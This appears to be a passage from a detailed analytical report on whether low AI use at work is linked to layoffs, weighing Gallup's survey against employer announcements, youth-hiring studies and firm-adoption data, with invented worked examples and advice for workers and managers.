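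| Comparison | Low users among the laid-off | Expected from a lottery | Share of layoffs chosen by low AI use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology, not corrected for timing | 49% | 23% | about 34% |
| Technology, corrected for timing | 49% | 36% | about 20% |
| Whole workforce, not corrected for timing | 62% | 50% | about 24% |
| Whole workforce, corrected for timing | 62% | 56–60% | 5–14% |

Even after the correction, employers would have had to choose about one in five laid-off technology workers for using too little AI. That would be a widespread practice, far more common than the public cases from before February 2026 show. The estimate is very uncertain. Sampling error in the 49% alone would allow anything from about 4% to 37%, and accounting for Gallup's weighting would widen that range. The share needed would be smaller if AI users also found new jobs faster or worked in occupations with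 fewer layoffs.

Selection through performance ratings could be more common than the public cases suggest, because it needs no explicit rule about AI. A manager who thinks well of people who try new tools might rate them slightly higher, and the company might then lay off the workers with the lowest ratings. Neither the manager nor the laid-off person would necessarily think of this as selection by AI use. It would also be hard to distinguish from a case in which AI users earned higher ratings by doing better work.

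In Gallup's figures for the whole workforce, infrequent AI users were no more likely to be laid off than frequent users. That fits a rule against refusing AI better than it fits ranking people by how much they use it. If companies ranked people by token usage and cut from the bottom, risk should fall steadily as use rises, at least to the extent that people who use AI more often also use more tokens. A rule like Coinbase's, which affected only people who had not set up the tools, would produce a gap between non-users and everyone else. The figures are also consistent with employers ignoring AI use altogether.

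A later Gallup survey would be a better test, because it would include people laid off after more employers began to track and reward AI use. If employers now commonly choose whom to lay off by AI use, the gap should grow, especially among people in the same occupation who lost their jobs recently. Company records would be a more direct test, because they could show whether low users were more likely to lose their jobs than colleagues with the same role, level and performance rating. Repeating the comparison without matching on performance rating would also capture any effect that AI use had on layoffs through performance reviews.

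## Why laid-off workers rarely blame AI and employers often do

Only 1% of the laid-off workers in Gallup's February survey named AI or automation as the primary cause of their layoff. In May, American employers gave AI as the reason for 40% of the job cuts they announced, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report May 2026* (2026). Jim Harter said the 1% surprised him more than any other result, The Spokesman-Review reports.

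Workers and employers differ in how often they blame AI mostly because Gallup and Challenger collected their figures at different times and counted different layoffs. Some workers probably also don't know why they lost their jobs, and some employers are probably using AI as an excuse.

### How the two figures are made

Gallup asked laid-off people to describe the primary reason for their layoff in their own words. According to HRD, the most common answers were restructuring (15%), cost-cutting (11%) and economic conditions (11%). Fox Business reports that 3% said their employer had eliminated their role. About seven of the 660 people (1%) named AI or automation. People tend to answer an open question like this with whatever comes to mind first, so someone who thought AI had played a part in a restructuring might well have answered "restructuring".

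Challenger, Gray & Christmas is an outplacement firm, which employers pay to help the people they lay off find new work. Each month it adds up the job cuts that employers have announced and sorts them by the reason the employer gave. In its May report, the cuts listed by reason add up to exactly the total of 97,006, so each cut seems to be counted under only one reason, even when a company names several. When a company cites AI as one factor in its cuts, as the insurer Allstate did according to Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026), someone has to decide whether to count them under AI or another reason.

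### Comparing the same period

Employers cited AI much less often before Gallup's survey than in May. The table combines the May and November figures with those in Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report December 2025* (2026) and the June edition of its *Challenger Report* (2026). The AI count for 2023 and 2024 is the difference between two published totals, and the January 2026 count comes from a rounded percentage.

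| Period | Announced job cuts | Cuts for which employers cited AI | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 and 2024 | 1,483,035 | 16,989 | 1% |
| 2025 | 1,206,374 | 54,836 | 5% |
| January 2026 | 108,435 | about 7,600 | 7% |
| May 2026 | 97,006 | 38,579 | 40% |
| June 2026 | 45,849 | 14,029 | 31% |
| October 2026 | 43,994 | 1,265 | 3% |
| November 2026 | 75,321 | 20,992 | 28% |

Four in five of Gallup's laid-off respondents had lost their jobs in the year before the survey, when employers cited AI for about 5% of announced cuts. Most of the others lost theirs when the share was nearer 1%. If the respondents had come from the announced cuts in these proportions, about 4% of them would have lost jobs that their employers said they were cutting because of AI. The figure to set beside Gallup's 1% is therefore about 4%, not 40%. (This is a reconstruction, and so are the other comparisons below.)

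Sampling error could account for some of the remaining gap. The 1% is based on only about seven people, so the true share could be 2%, or nearly 3% if weighting doubled the variance.

### Comparing the same layoffs

Most layoffs never appear in Challenger's count, which misses unannounced cuts such as a restaurant letting two cooks go. In March 2026 employers announced 60,620 cuts, about 3% of the 1.9 million layoffs and discharges that James and Pendell quote from the Bureau of Labor Statistics for that month.

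In the year before Gallup's survey, employers cited AI for about 62,000 announced cuts. If layoffs and discharges ran at 1.6 million a month, as they did in January 2026, those cuts were about 0.3% of the year's total. By this comparison, Gallup's 1% is higher than the announcements suggest.

Both 0.3% and 4% are imperfect benchmarks. People laid off by large companies that announce their cuts may be overrepresented among those still out of work, which would raise the expected figure above 0.3%. Smaller employers may also cut jobs because of AI without announcing it. But Gallup's result falls between the two, so there may be no contradiction to explain for the period it covers. Even the record 38,579 cuts in May equal about 2% of the layoffs and discharges in a month like March.

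In a similar tally, Goldman Sachs economists Sarah Dong and Joseph Briggs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 to October 2026, according to *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026). That is about 5,000 a month. Challenger's total from 2023 to October 2026 is close, at about 193,000, but the agreement doesn't confirm that AI caused the layoffs, because both tallies rely on what companies said.

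The tally also leaves out hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave. Goldman used a model to estimate that AI was causing a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in affected industries as of June, more than twice the monthly average of its layoff tally. Some of AI's effect on employment may therefore occur without layoffs, so no laid-off worker could report it to Gallup.

### Announcements come before layoffs

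An employer can announce a cut long before anyone loses a job, and some announced cuts never happen. Procter & Gamble, for example, said in November that it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030, as Blumenfeld (2026) reports in *Challenger Report*. CME Group (2026) advises caution with Challenger's figures partly because they do not separate near-term layoffs from later ones.

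This delay makes the comparison with May's 40% even less meaningful. People who were out of work in February 2026 had lost their jobs after announcements made even earlier, when companies rarely mentioned AI.

If the delay is an important part of the explanation, more laid-off workers should name AI once employers have carried out the cuts they announced in 2026. Gallup could test this by asking the same open question again. The result probably won't match any particular month of Challenger's count, because the AI share fell from 40% in May to 3% in October, then rose to 28% in November. November's rise came largely from consumer product makers and insurers, whereas technology companies had dominated earlier in the year. These swings suggest that the monthly share depends heavily on what a few large companies announce.

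### Whether employers tell workers about AI

James and Pendell suggest that AI may have influenced some of the decisions that workers described as restructuring, cost-cutting or the elimination of their role. Those three answers add up to 29%, which is a generous upper limit on AI's unreported influence, because companies restructured and cut costs long before they used AI tools.

Since March 2025, New York's form for reporting mass layoffs has asked employers whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed. In nearly a year, the state received more than 750 notices from 162 employers, covering almost 28,300 workers, and none of the employers gave AI as a reason, according to Government Technology's *How many companies in N.Y. have reported replacing employees with AI?* HR Grapevine's *NYC labor data reveals zero cases of AI-driven layoffs* (2026) lists Amazon, Goldman Sachs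 and Morgan Stanley among those employers.

This was almost the same year in which most of Gallup's respondents lost their jobs. If employers had cited AI on the form as often as in their public announcements, they would have attributed about 1,400 job losses to it. In New York's official paperwork, employers blamed AI even less than Gallup's respondents did, so employers don't always blame AI more than workers do.

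The blank boxes could mean that AI was not causing mass layoffs in New York or that employers were not reporting it. National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026) gives reasons why employers might not report it. The state added the question without changing the law behind the form, so employers may not know whether they have to answer, what counts as automation, or whether AI must be the only cause. An employer that ticks the box also has to name the technology responsible, which is harder than mentioning AI in a press release. Employment lawyer Michael Goldfarb says that without clear guidance "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox" (Giella, 2026, *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*).

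Amazon's explanations show how hard it can be to assign a single cause to layoffs. In June 2025 its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told staff that efficiency gains from AI would reduce the corporate workforce. Amazon announced 14,000 job cuts that October, which Jassy attributed to "culture" and to layers of management built up during years of rapid growth, as Fortune (2026) reported. Another 16,000 cuts followed in January. An Amazon manager answering Gallup's survey could have chosen "restructuring" based on Jassy's later explanation or AI based on his June memo.

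Better evidence may come from California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed a law on 30 September 2026 that requires employers to disclose when AI or other automated technology causes a mass layoff (Littler, *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*, 2026). Giella says the law takes effect in July 2027. The state will also publish quarterly totals. Researchers could then compare what a company tells the state, its investors and the people it lays off.

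### Whether companies exaggerate the role of AI

Saying that AI lets a company manage with fewer people sounds more impressive than admitting that it hired too many or lost customers. Critics call blaming AI for such layoffs "AI washing". Share prices show little sign that investors reward it.

Mark Ma and colleagues studied hundreds of AI investment and layoff announcements by American public companies over five years. The average share-price reaction to AI-related layoffs was close to zero, Ma writes in Fortune's *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026). Some companies did better, including the payments company Block, whose shares jumped. Managers may have hoped for a similar jump, so the near-zero average does not rule out that they blamed AI to raise their share price. The reaction might also have been worse if the same companies had blamed falling sales. To measure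 how the AI explanation affects share prices, researchers would need to compare these layoffs with similar ones that companies explained in other ways.

Surveys of executives give a stronger reason for doubt. Ma cites a study by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta in which about 90% of executives said AI had not yet raised productivity at their companies. Iowa PBS, probably describing the same survey, says 90% of more than 6,000 senior executives reported no effect on productivity or employment. If AI were replacing workers across the economy, more executives should have reported an effect.

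However, the survey counts companies while Challenger counts jobs, so a small number of large technology companies could account for most of the 40% even if nine in ten executives elsewhere saw no effect. Technology companies announced 38,242 of the 97,006 cuts in May, and technology was the main industry citing AI. The survey makes widespread replacement unlikely, but it cannot show that any particular company exaggerated AI's role.

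Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour-market analytics firm Lightcast, says its data show no sign of AI replacing large numbers of workers. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026), which quotes Magrini, suggests that a plan that doesn't specify the work AI will change looks much like ordinary cost-cutting. A company's claim to have replaced 300 support workers is more credible if the company can say which requests its software now handles and how many it handled before the layoffs.

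### Cuts that pay for AI

A company can also cut jobs to pay for AI, even if AI does none of the work those employees did. Data centres, chips and software subscriptions are expensive, and payroll is one of the few large costs that managers can reduce quickly. Andy Challenger, the outplacement firm's chief revenue officer, said in April that money for jobs was going to AI whether or not AI was replacing the people in them. Ma and colleagues found that some companies began laying people off to free up capital before they invested heavily in AI.

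When a company cuts jobs to help pay for AI infrastructure such as data centres, the employer can truthfully cite AI and the worker can truthfully cite cost-cutting. Public figures do not show how common this is, because Challenger counts these layoffs in the same category as those where software took over the work. The order of events would help distinguish the two. If a company cuts a team before it has any tool that could do the team's work, AI has not yet replaced those workers.

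Recessions could make it even harder to tell why workers were laid off. Goldman's Joseph Briggs found that companies have historically waited for downturns to make layoffs tied to automation (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). Both the company and the worker would then have good reason to blame the economy, even if software permanently took over the job.

### What workers say when a survey mentions AI

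Workers blame AI more often when pollsters ask about it directly. Between 30 July and 4 August 2026, the polling firm YouGov asked 1,250 employed adults whether they had lost a job because of AI since 2023. About 3% said yes, according to the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon, who commissioned the poll and reports it in Fortune's *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now* (2026).

The 3% is a share of employed people, while Gallup's 1% is a share of laid-off people. If about 1% of workers lose a job each month, there would be 43 job losses for every 100 workers over the 43 months from January 2023 to July 2026, counting repeat losses by the same person. Three of those 43 would be about 7%, well above Gallup's 1%.

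The 7% may be too high. It rests on fewer than 40 people, and when nearly everyone answers no, a few careless or mistaken yeses can make up much of the total. Dixon also points out that workers can't always know whether AI was to blame. But YouGov asked only people with jobs, so it missed anyone who had lost work to AI and was still looking.

Resume Genius' *2026 AI Layoffs Report* gives a far higher figure. On 29 July 2026, the company, which sells résumé software, surveyed 1,000 people who had lost jobs in the previous two years through downsizing, restructuring or budget cuts. Of these, 22% said their employer had told them directly that automation had replaced their role, and another 31% suspected AI was involved. Among technology workers, 39% said their employer had told them this.

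The survey is more recent than Gallup's, and 39% of its respondents had lost their jobs in the previous six months, when companies were citing AI more often. But 22% is hard to believe as a national figure. With 1.6 million layoffs and discharges a month, it would mean that some 350,000 people a month were told automation had taken their job, about nine times the number of AI cuts that employers announced in the record month of May. Even if half of the official total were dismissals for cause or other separations that the survey excluded, the number would be over four times that record. People who join online survey panels may differ from other laid-off workers, and some people will choose automation from a list of answers who would never have mentioned it themselves.

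Suspicion also varied more by age than direct confirmation did. Among respondents aged 18 to 29, 39% suspected AI without having heard it from their employer, compared with 25% of those aged 46 to 61. The shares who said their employer had told them were 27% and 21%. Some of the suspicion may reflect general worry about AI, so adding the 31% to the 22% would not give a reliable count of jobs lost to AI.

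### Losing a job to AI and losing it as a non-user

Gallup's 1% figure is about whether AI caused the layoff, while its finding about non-users is about who was laid off, whatever the cause, so either could be true without the other.

Suppose a company closes its translation team because software now does the work. A translator there who used AI every day has still lost a job to AI. Suppose another company loses its largest client, has to cut a tenth of its staff, and chooses people who never took up its AI tools. AI has not taken over any of their work, and they would probably mention the lost client if asked for the primary reason they were laid off.

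The 1% figure is therefore evidence mainly against the idea that AI had directly replaced many of the people who were out of work in early 2026. It does not refute the link between low AI use and layoffs. Challenger's 40% figure does not support that link either, because a company that says AI lets it employ fewer people has not said how it will choose whom to keep.

Only about seven of Gallup's 660 laid-off respondents, or 1%, named AI or automation as the main cause, which puts some limit on how openly employers could have been selecting people by AI use. To produce the part of the whole-workforce gap that remains after the correction for timing, employers would have had to choose roughly 5% to 14% of laid-off workers, or 33 to 92 of the respondents, for using AI too little. If they did, most of those people either didn't know or described the reason as something else, such as a poor performance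 rating.

A survey could ask laid-off people whether AI had taken over any of their tasks and, separately, whether their employer had ever tracked or commented on how much they used it. Workers would still be guessing about how their employer chose whom to lay off, but researchers would no longer have to infer this from answers about whether AI had replaced their work.

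## How the finding fits with data on AI-exposed jobs and AI-adopting employers

Gallup found that people who used AI at work were less likely than non-users to be out of work because of a layoff. Studies of whole occupations seem to contradict this. In the United States and France, hiring of young people has weakened most in occupations where AI could do the largest share of the work, and many people in those occupations use AI.

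These studies sort occupations by AI exposure, meaning how much of the work AI could do or speed up. A customer service agent who has never opened a chatbot has the same exposure as a colleague who uses one all day. Economists can therefore use these studies to tell whether customer service agents are doing worse than electricians, but not whether agents who use AI are doing worse than those who don't.

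### Young workers in exposed occupations

The most detailed American figures come from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses payroll records from companies that pay their staff through ADP. The records cover between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month from January 2021 to June 2026. The paper sorts occupations into five groups by AI exposure and compares employment in each group with its level in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

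By June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds had fallen by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grown by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the more exposed groups was therefore about 19% lower than it would have been if it had grown as fast as in the others. Older workers showed no comparable gap. Across all ages, employment rose by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the most exposed group, so there was no sign of mass job losses.

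Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the 19% gap. In a separate comparison, employment of young people did 18 percentage points worse in the most exposed group than in the least exposed. Accounting for the share of college graduates in each occupation halved this gap to 9 points. Also accounting for interest rates and remote work left a gap of 8 points, small enough to be due to chance. The lower figures are not clearly better estimates, though, because AI may be especially good at work that relies on textbook knowledge. If so, adjusting for education would remove part of AI's real effect.

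Employment in the more and less exposed occupations had also begun to diverge before ChatGPT's release, particularly during the pandemic, and the recent gap is smaller in national surveys than in ADP's records. But the gap persists when the researchers exclude technology companies and computer occupations, so a slump in software jobs does not fully explain it.

The way people use AI also seems to matter. The researchers used data from Anthropic on what people ask its chatbot, Claude, to separate occupations where people mostly have AI do tasks for them from those where they mostly use it to help with their own work. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell where AI mostly did the tasks, by about 10 percentage points for each standard deviation increase in such use. It did not fall in the same way where AI mostly helped. Among workers aged 41 to 49, using AI mostly for help went with slightly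 faster job growth. Gallup's question about how often people use AI does not distinguish between these two kinds of use.

Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found in *Generative AI* (Banque de France, October 2026) that permanent hires of young people in France had fallen more since late 2022 in the occupations most exposed to AI than in others. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the loss at 75,000 permanent hires a year among people aged 21 to 29. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) reports a 28% fall in junior hiring in office jobs and links it to remote work, on the grounds that jobs people can do from home are easier to automate.

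According to the Journal du Net headline, AI is replacing remote employees first, but a fall in hiring does not mean that existing employees have lost their jobs. Remote work also explains little of the American pattern. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues accounted for it alone, the 18-point difference shrank only to 15. The French figures therefore only weakly support the idea that AI explains why Gallup found so many remote workers among the laid-off.

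Canada does not show the same pattern. Statistics Canada used labour force surveys from January 2006 to August 2026 to compare the six months before ChatGPT's release with the most recent six. According to CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026), the hiring rate for workers aged 15 to 29 fell from 4% to 3.3% in jobs with low AI exposure, and from 3.2% to 3% in jobs where AI was more likely to replace people. These are relative declines of about 18% and 6%.

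Coding jobs did worse, with the hiring rate falling from 2.5% to 1.9%. Tahsin Mehdi, who co-wrote the study, points out that the rate had been above 5% around 2020 and 2021, so companies may have been correcting for overhiring during the pandemic. Mehdi also mentions tariffs and swings in immigration, which make it hard to isolate any effect of AI.

The Canadian and American results may differ partly because they cover different workers. The Canadian group starts at age 15 and must include many students in shops and restaurants, whose jobs have low AI exposure and whose hiring may have weakened for other reasons. ADP's records overrepresent large companies and exposed occupations. Still, the Canadian study is a reason not to treat the 19% gap as a general rule about AI and young workers.

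### How AI users can be safer in a riskier occupation

Even if exposed occupations have more layoffs, workers in them who use AI can still be less likely to lose their jobs than those who don't. An invented example with two occupations of equal size shows how.

| Invented example | AI users laid off | Non-users laid off | Everyone laid off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed occupation | 60 of 750 (8%) | 40 of 250 (16%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
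| Unexposed occupation | 4 of 200 (2%) | 26 of 800 (3.25%) | 30 of 1,000 (3%) |
| Both together | 64 of 950 (6.7%) | 66 of 1,050 (6.3%) | 130 of 2,000 (6.5%) |

AI users are half as likely as non-users to be laid off in the exposed occupation, and also less likely to be laid off in the unexposed one. But they are slightly more likely to be laid off overall, because 79% of them work in the riskier occupation, compared with 24% of non-users. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox.

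Layoffs are more than three times as high in occupations where most people use AI, but within the same occupation, AI users are less likely than non-users to be laid off. Neither comparison shows that AI use causes or prevents layoffs, since users and non-users may differ in other ways.

Gallup found that AI users were less likely to be laid off overall, so the real gap between occupations is probably smaller than in this example. If the layoff rates in the exposed occupation were halved, to 4% for users and 8% for non-users, its overall rate would be 5%, still above the other occupation's 3%. But users would then also have the lower rate across both occupations, at 3.6% compared with 4.4% for non-users.

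Gallup's figures by industry closely resemble this second version. Technology, where people use AI most, had twice its proportional share of the layoffs. Technology workers who used AI at least monthly had a 6% predicted probability of being laid off, compared with 18% for other technology workers. In other industries, NDTV gives the probabilities as 3% for users and 5% for non-users.

A technology worker who used AI regularly was therefore about twice as likely to have been laid off as an AI user in other industries, and no safer than a non-user in those industries. These layoff rates are probably too high, but the comparison should still hold if they are all overstated by a similar proportion. Within the same industry, AI use was associated with a lower risk of layoff, which is a much narrower advantage than the headlines suggested.

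### Weak hiring does not show up as layoffs

The studies of young workers may also be compatible with Gallup's finding because they mostly describe people who never got a job. Gallup would not count a graduate who applies for jobs but gets no offers as employed or as laid off, so its comparison of AI users and non-users would leave that person out.

Employment in an occupation can shrink a good deal this way. Suppose a bank has 100 junior analysts, and 20 leave for other jobs each year. If the bank stops replacing them, it will have 80 analysts a year later without laying anyone off.

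If this has been happening, hiring in exposed jobs should have weakened while the rate at which people leave or lose those jobs stayed level or fell. Several studies report on both hiring and departures. Besides those already described, the Bank of Canada has examined why the risk of unemployment in exposed occupations rose after 2019, and Gizmodo has reported on an Irish government study of early-career jobs.

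| Study | Hiring in exposed jobs | People leaving or losing exposed jobs |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Young people's hiring fell behind that in less exposed jobs | Rate fell at least as much as in less exposed jobs |
| France, Bergeaud and colleagues | Young people's permanent hires fell more than in other jobs | Contract terminations also declined |
| Canada, Statistics Canada | Young people's hiring fell less than in jobs with low exposure | No broad evidence of a substantial increase |
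| Canada, Bank of Canada | Unemployed people had more trouble finding work | Rate stayed about equal to that in less exposed jobs |
| Ireland, government report | Changes came mainly through hiring and entry | Displacement of existing workers was not the main cause |

Four of the five studies found that the problem in exposed occupations was mainly weak hiring, rather than more people losing or leaving their jobs. The fifth, from Statistics Canada, found no unusual weakness in those occupations. *The Weakest Link*, a study of Canada's youth labour market, attributes more than 89% of the recent rise in youth unemployment there to weak hiring, but that figure covers all young people, not only those in exposed jobs.

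This is good support for the explanation, but the American and Canadian rates count everyone who leaves a job, including people who resign. Layoffs can rise while the total falls if fewer people are resigning. For example, if monthly resignations drop from 2.5% to 1.9% of workers and layoffs rise by nearly a third, from 1% to 1.3%, total departures still fall from 3.5% to 3.2%. People resign less when jobs are hard to find, so this could well have happened.

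According to Brynjolfsson and colleagues, one study (Hyman and colleagues, 2026) did find "suggestive evidence" of higher layoff rates among college-educated workers in exposed jobs in California. This result matters here because it concerns layoffs specifically, in a state with a large technology industry. But even if layoffs have risen in exposed occupations, AI users there could still be less likely to be laid off than non-users, as the invented example shows.

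Weak hiring has some effect on Gallup's data because it keeps laid-off people out of work for longer. If hiring has slowed most in exposed occupations, where many people use AI, the share of AI users among the laid-off should have risen. This may be hiding part of the gap between users and non-users within each occupation. Faster rehiring of AI users than of non-users in the same occupation would instead make the gap look larger.

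Gallup's survey contains few of the young people for whom the American study found a problem. Workers aged 22 to 25 are less than 10% of the ADP sample, and about 57% of them were in the two most exposed groups of occupations in 2022, so young people in exposed jobs are less than 6% of that sample. If they made up the same share of Gallup's 660 laid-off respondents, there would be fewer than 40 of them (this report's estimate). Gallup's result therefore provides very little evidence about whether using AI helps a 23-year-old programmer keep a job, and none about whether it helps one get a first job.

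### Employers that have adopted AI

AI users are more likely than non-users to work for an organisation that has adopted AI, and those organisations are cutting staff more often than ones that have not. Kemp compared what employees said about the two kinds of organisation in Gallup's February survey.

| Employees who said their organisation was | Hiring and expanding | Letting people go and shrinking | Difference |
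|---|---|---|---|
| AI adopters, all sizes | 34% | 23% | +11 points |
| Non-adopters, all sizes | 28% | 16% | +12 points |
| AI adopters with 10,000 or more staff | 30% | 33% | −3 points |
| Non-adopters with 10,000 or more staff | 36% | 23% | +13 points |

Across organisations of all sizes, AI adopters had more hiring and more cuts than non-adopters, but the balance between the two was almost the same. Adoption therefore went with more staff turnover but no visible tendency to shrink. Employees at adopters were also more likely to report disruptive change in their workplace in the past year (27%, compared with 17% at non-adopters).

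Among organisations with at least 10,000 staff, however, adopters were slightly more likely to be shrinking than growing, while non-adopters were clearly more likely to be growing. AI may have allowed some very large companies to manage with fewer people. But Kemp does not report comparing employers within the same industry. A large technology company that hired too many people in 2021, for example, would probably have adopted AI and cut staff even if neither caused the other. A company might also buy AI tools as part of a cost-cutting programme that was already under way.

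These percentages are based on employees' answers, so they don't show what share of organisations or jobs was affected. If a company of 50,000 people cuts 500 jobs, all the remaining employees could truthfully report a reduction, though only 1% of the staff lost their jobs. Gallup also relied on employees to identify adopters, counting those who said that, to the best of their knowledge, their organisation had implemented AI.

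If 60% of AI users and 22% of non-users work for adopters, and layoffs are 1.44 times as common there (the ratio of 23% to 16%), AI users would be about 15% more likely than non-users to be laid off purely because of where they work. The 60% and 22% are guesses, though they are consistent with the 41% of all employees who told Gallup they work for adopters. The true effect is probably smaller, since large employers often adopt AI and a report of cuts there may involve only a small part of the staff.

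More frequent cuts at AI users' employers therefore do not explain Gallup's result and may hide part of the gap. A simple check would be to ask laid-off people whether their former employer had adopted AI, then compare users with non-users among those who said yes.

European evidence on employers is similar to Gallup's overall figures. Bergeaud and colleagues found that total employment at French firms reporting intensive AI use did not differ significantly from that at other firms. The Banque de France (2026) reported in May that euro-area manufacturers and service companies using AI more intensively tended to expect faster employment growth. Genre and Parpais report a more negative longer-term outlook among some 7,000 French firms surveyed in early 2026, which expected AI to have a moderately negative effect on employment over the next three years.

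Comparing AI-adopting companies with other companies can mislead for the same reason as comparing individual AI users with non-users. The adopters may be successful companies that had money to invest and would have grown anyway. Brynjolfsson and colleagues consider such comparisons promising, but warn that companies choose whether to adopt AI, that adoption is hard to measure, and that a company may change its hiring in anticipation of AI before it uses any.

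### Studies that follow individual workers

None of the studies above records both whether a person used AI and whether that person later lost a job, data that would be the most direct evidence on Gallup's claim.

*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, 2025) offers a closer comparison. The Danish study surveyed about 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations on their use of AI chatbots and linked their answers to official records of their jobs and pay. It found no significant effect of chatbot use on earnings or recorded hours in any of the occupations. If AI use strongly affected whether people kept their jobs, the earnings of users and non-users should have begun to diverge.

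That result makes it unlikely that using AI gave Danish workers much protection during the period it covers, but it does not rule out a gap as large as the one Gallup found across the whole American workforce. That gap, about 1.2 percentage points by the earlier reconstruction, would lower non-users' average earnings by only about 1%, which a study of pay could easily miss. The surveys also date from 2023 and 2024, before employers such as Shopify and Coinbase began requiring staff to use AI. A threefold gap like the one in technology would be easier to detect, but only in a study that followed enough technology workers through a period of heavy layoffs.

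## What workers and managers can do with the finding

Gallup's finding is of limited help to a worker deciding whether to start using AI, or to a manager deciding whether to require it or measure how much each employee uses it. Gallup compared people who already differed in their AI use, so it did not observe what happens when someone starts using AI or when an employer requires it.

### Whether a worker should start using AI

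Even if workers who don't use AI are laid off more often, starting to use it may not make a worker safer. If a company closes a support centre where few people use AI, a worker there who took up a chatbot the month before still loses the job.

Whether starting would help depends on why AI users are underrepresented among the laid-off.

| Possible reason | What starting would do for a worker |
|---|---|
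| AI users get more done | Lower the risk of layoff, if AI improves this person's work |
| AI users find new jobs sooner | Nothing for the current job, but perhaps a shorter search after losing it |
| Employers reward visible AI use | Lower the risk where the employer checks, even if the work gets no better |
| AI users already had safer jobs or were stronger workers | Nothing |

Several of these reasons may apply at once, and the mix will differ between employers. A worker usually knows things about their own case that they couldn't learn from a national survey, such as whether their company tracks AI use and whether AI suits their tasks.

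Workers applying for a new job may only need to list their AI skills on their CV. In the hiring experiment by Stephany and colleagues, certificates usually added little to the skills candidates listed. The main exception was office assistants without a degree, whose chance of an interview rose by up to 25 percentage points if they had a university certificate in AI.

Visible AI use can also count against a worker. *Remember When Bosses Were Forcing Their Workers to Use AI?* (Tangermann, 2026) describes experiments in which supervisors decided whether to trust an employee's report. They knew whether the employee had used AI, but did not judge the quality of the work. They trusted 68% of employees who had not used AI and 24% of those who had. This suggests that a worker could please a company that tracks AI use and still lose an immediate manager's trust, although the experiments did not involve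 layoff decisions.

Even if AI use caused the whole gap, most people would gain only a little security by starting. After the rough correction for timing, non-users in the whole workforce were 1.1 to 1.3 times as likely as users to be out of work because of a layoff. For a worker with a 5% chance of being laid off in the next year, starting would then lower the risk to between 3.8% and 4.5%. A technology worker could gain more. The corrected ratio there is about 1.6, which would lower a risk of 8% to 5%. (The starting risks are invented, and the ratios are reconstructions.)

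Trying AI takes little enough time to be sensible even for an uncertain benefit of this size. An hour a week for three months is 13 hours. Most people who use AI at least monthly say it saves them an hour or more a week, so a worker with the same experience would recover the time within another three months, whether or not using AI protected their job.

Workers can test whether AI helps them by timing a weekly task with and without it, including the time spent checking the result. If AI doesn't help after several attempts, it is unlikely to protect their jobs by raising their output, and they have little reason to keep using it unless their employer expects them to.

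There is also little reason to aim for heavy use. Across the whole workforce, frequent users were no less likely than infrequent users to have been laid off. Makridis found that frequent use was associated with slightly more burnout among employees who did not think their organisation had a clear AI strategy, though a clear strategy offset much of the difference.

### When starting is a bad idea

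AI is of little use in some jobs, and in others its mistakes can have serious consequences. Fortune reports that about a quarter of non-users with access to AI tools had tried them at work and not found them helpful. It also describes a lawyer who worries that colleagues who are already bad at finding relevant cases will use AI badly too, and that judges will punish them for false citations. In work like this, checking AI's output can take more time than using it saves.

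A worker should not use AI where the employer forbids it. Doing so could get the worker fired for cause, which threatens the job much more directly than the small risk of layoff that AI use might reduce. Fortune (2026), in another article on resistance to AI, reports that 78% of executives want to discipline people for using AI tools without approval. Yet 34% of workers do not know which tools their employer has approved, and only 21% have ever received a warning about AI policy. Asking first is safer than assuming that a free chatbot is allowed, particularly for anyone who handles customer or patient records.

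For workers who object to AI on ethical grounds, using it would mean acting against their values, and it may not make them any less likely to be laid off.

### Whether a manager should measure AI use

James and Pendell advise leaders to find out how much each team uses AI, and to treat this as "one indicator" of how prepared a workforce is for AI-related changes. This is reasonable advice for comparing teams. If most of a company's sales staff use AI and hardly any of its claims handlers do, a manager could ask why. The claims handlers may lack training, the tool may not work with their software, or they may have found that it makes too many mistakes. Each problem calls for a different response, and a manager could not tell which one applies from a count of log-ins.

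AI use is a weak indicator of an individual's value, and Gallup's finding does not justify choosing low users for a layoff. The survey recorded who was out of work but did not assess whether their employers had been right to let them go. A manager who cuts non-users because other employers seem to be doing so might be copying a pattern that came from department closures and slow job searches. Judging workers by usage counts can also penalise people who have been on leave.

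Gallup's Jim Harter opposes basing performance reviews on AI use, because employees might overuse the tools to game the system, The Spokesman-Review reports.

In an invented example, a software company pays $5 per million tokens and expects each engineer to use at least 100 million tokens a month. Two of its engineers, Ana and Ben, do similar work.

| Invented example | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens used in the month | 60 million | 150 million |
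| Cost of the tokens | $300 | $750 |
| Software faults fixed, after testing | 20 | 12 |
| Token cost per fault fixed | $15 | $62.50 |
| Meets the target | No | Yes |

Ana fixes more faults than Ben at less than half the cost, but only Ben meets the target. The next month, she has an AI agent write unneeded summaries of old code. This uses another 40 million tokens, which raises her measured AI use by two-thirds and brings her up to the target. It also costs the company $200 more and takes enough of her time that she fixes 19 faults instead of 20.

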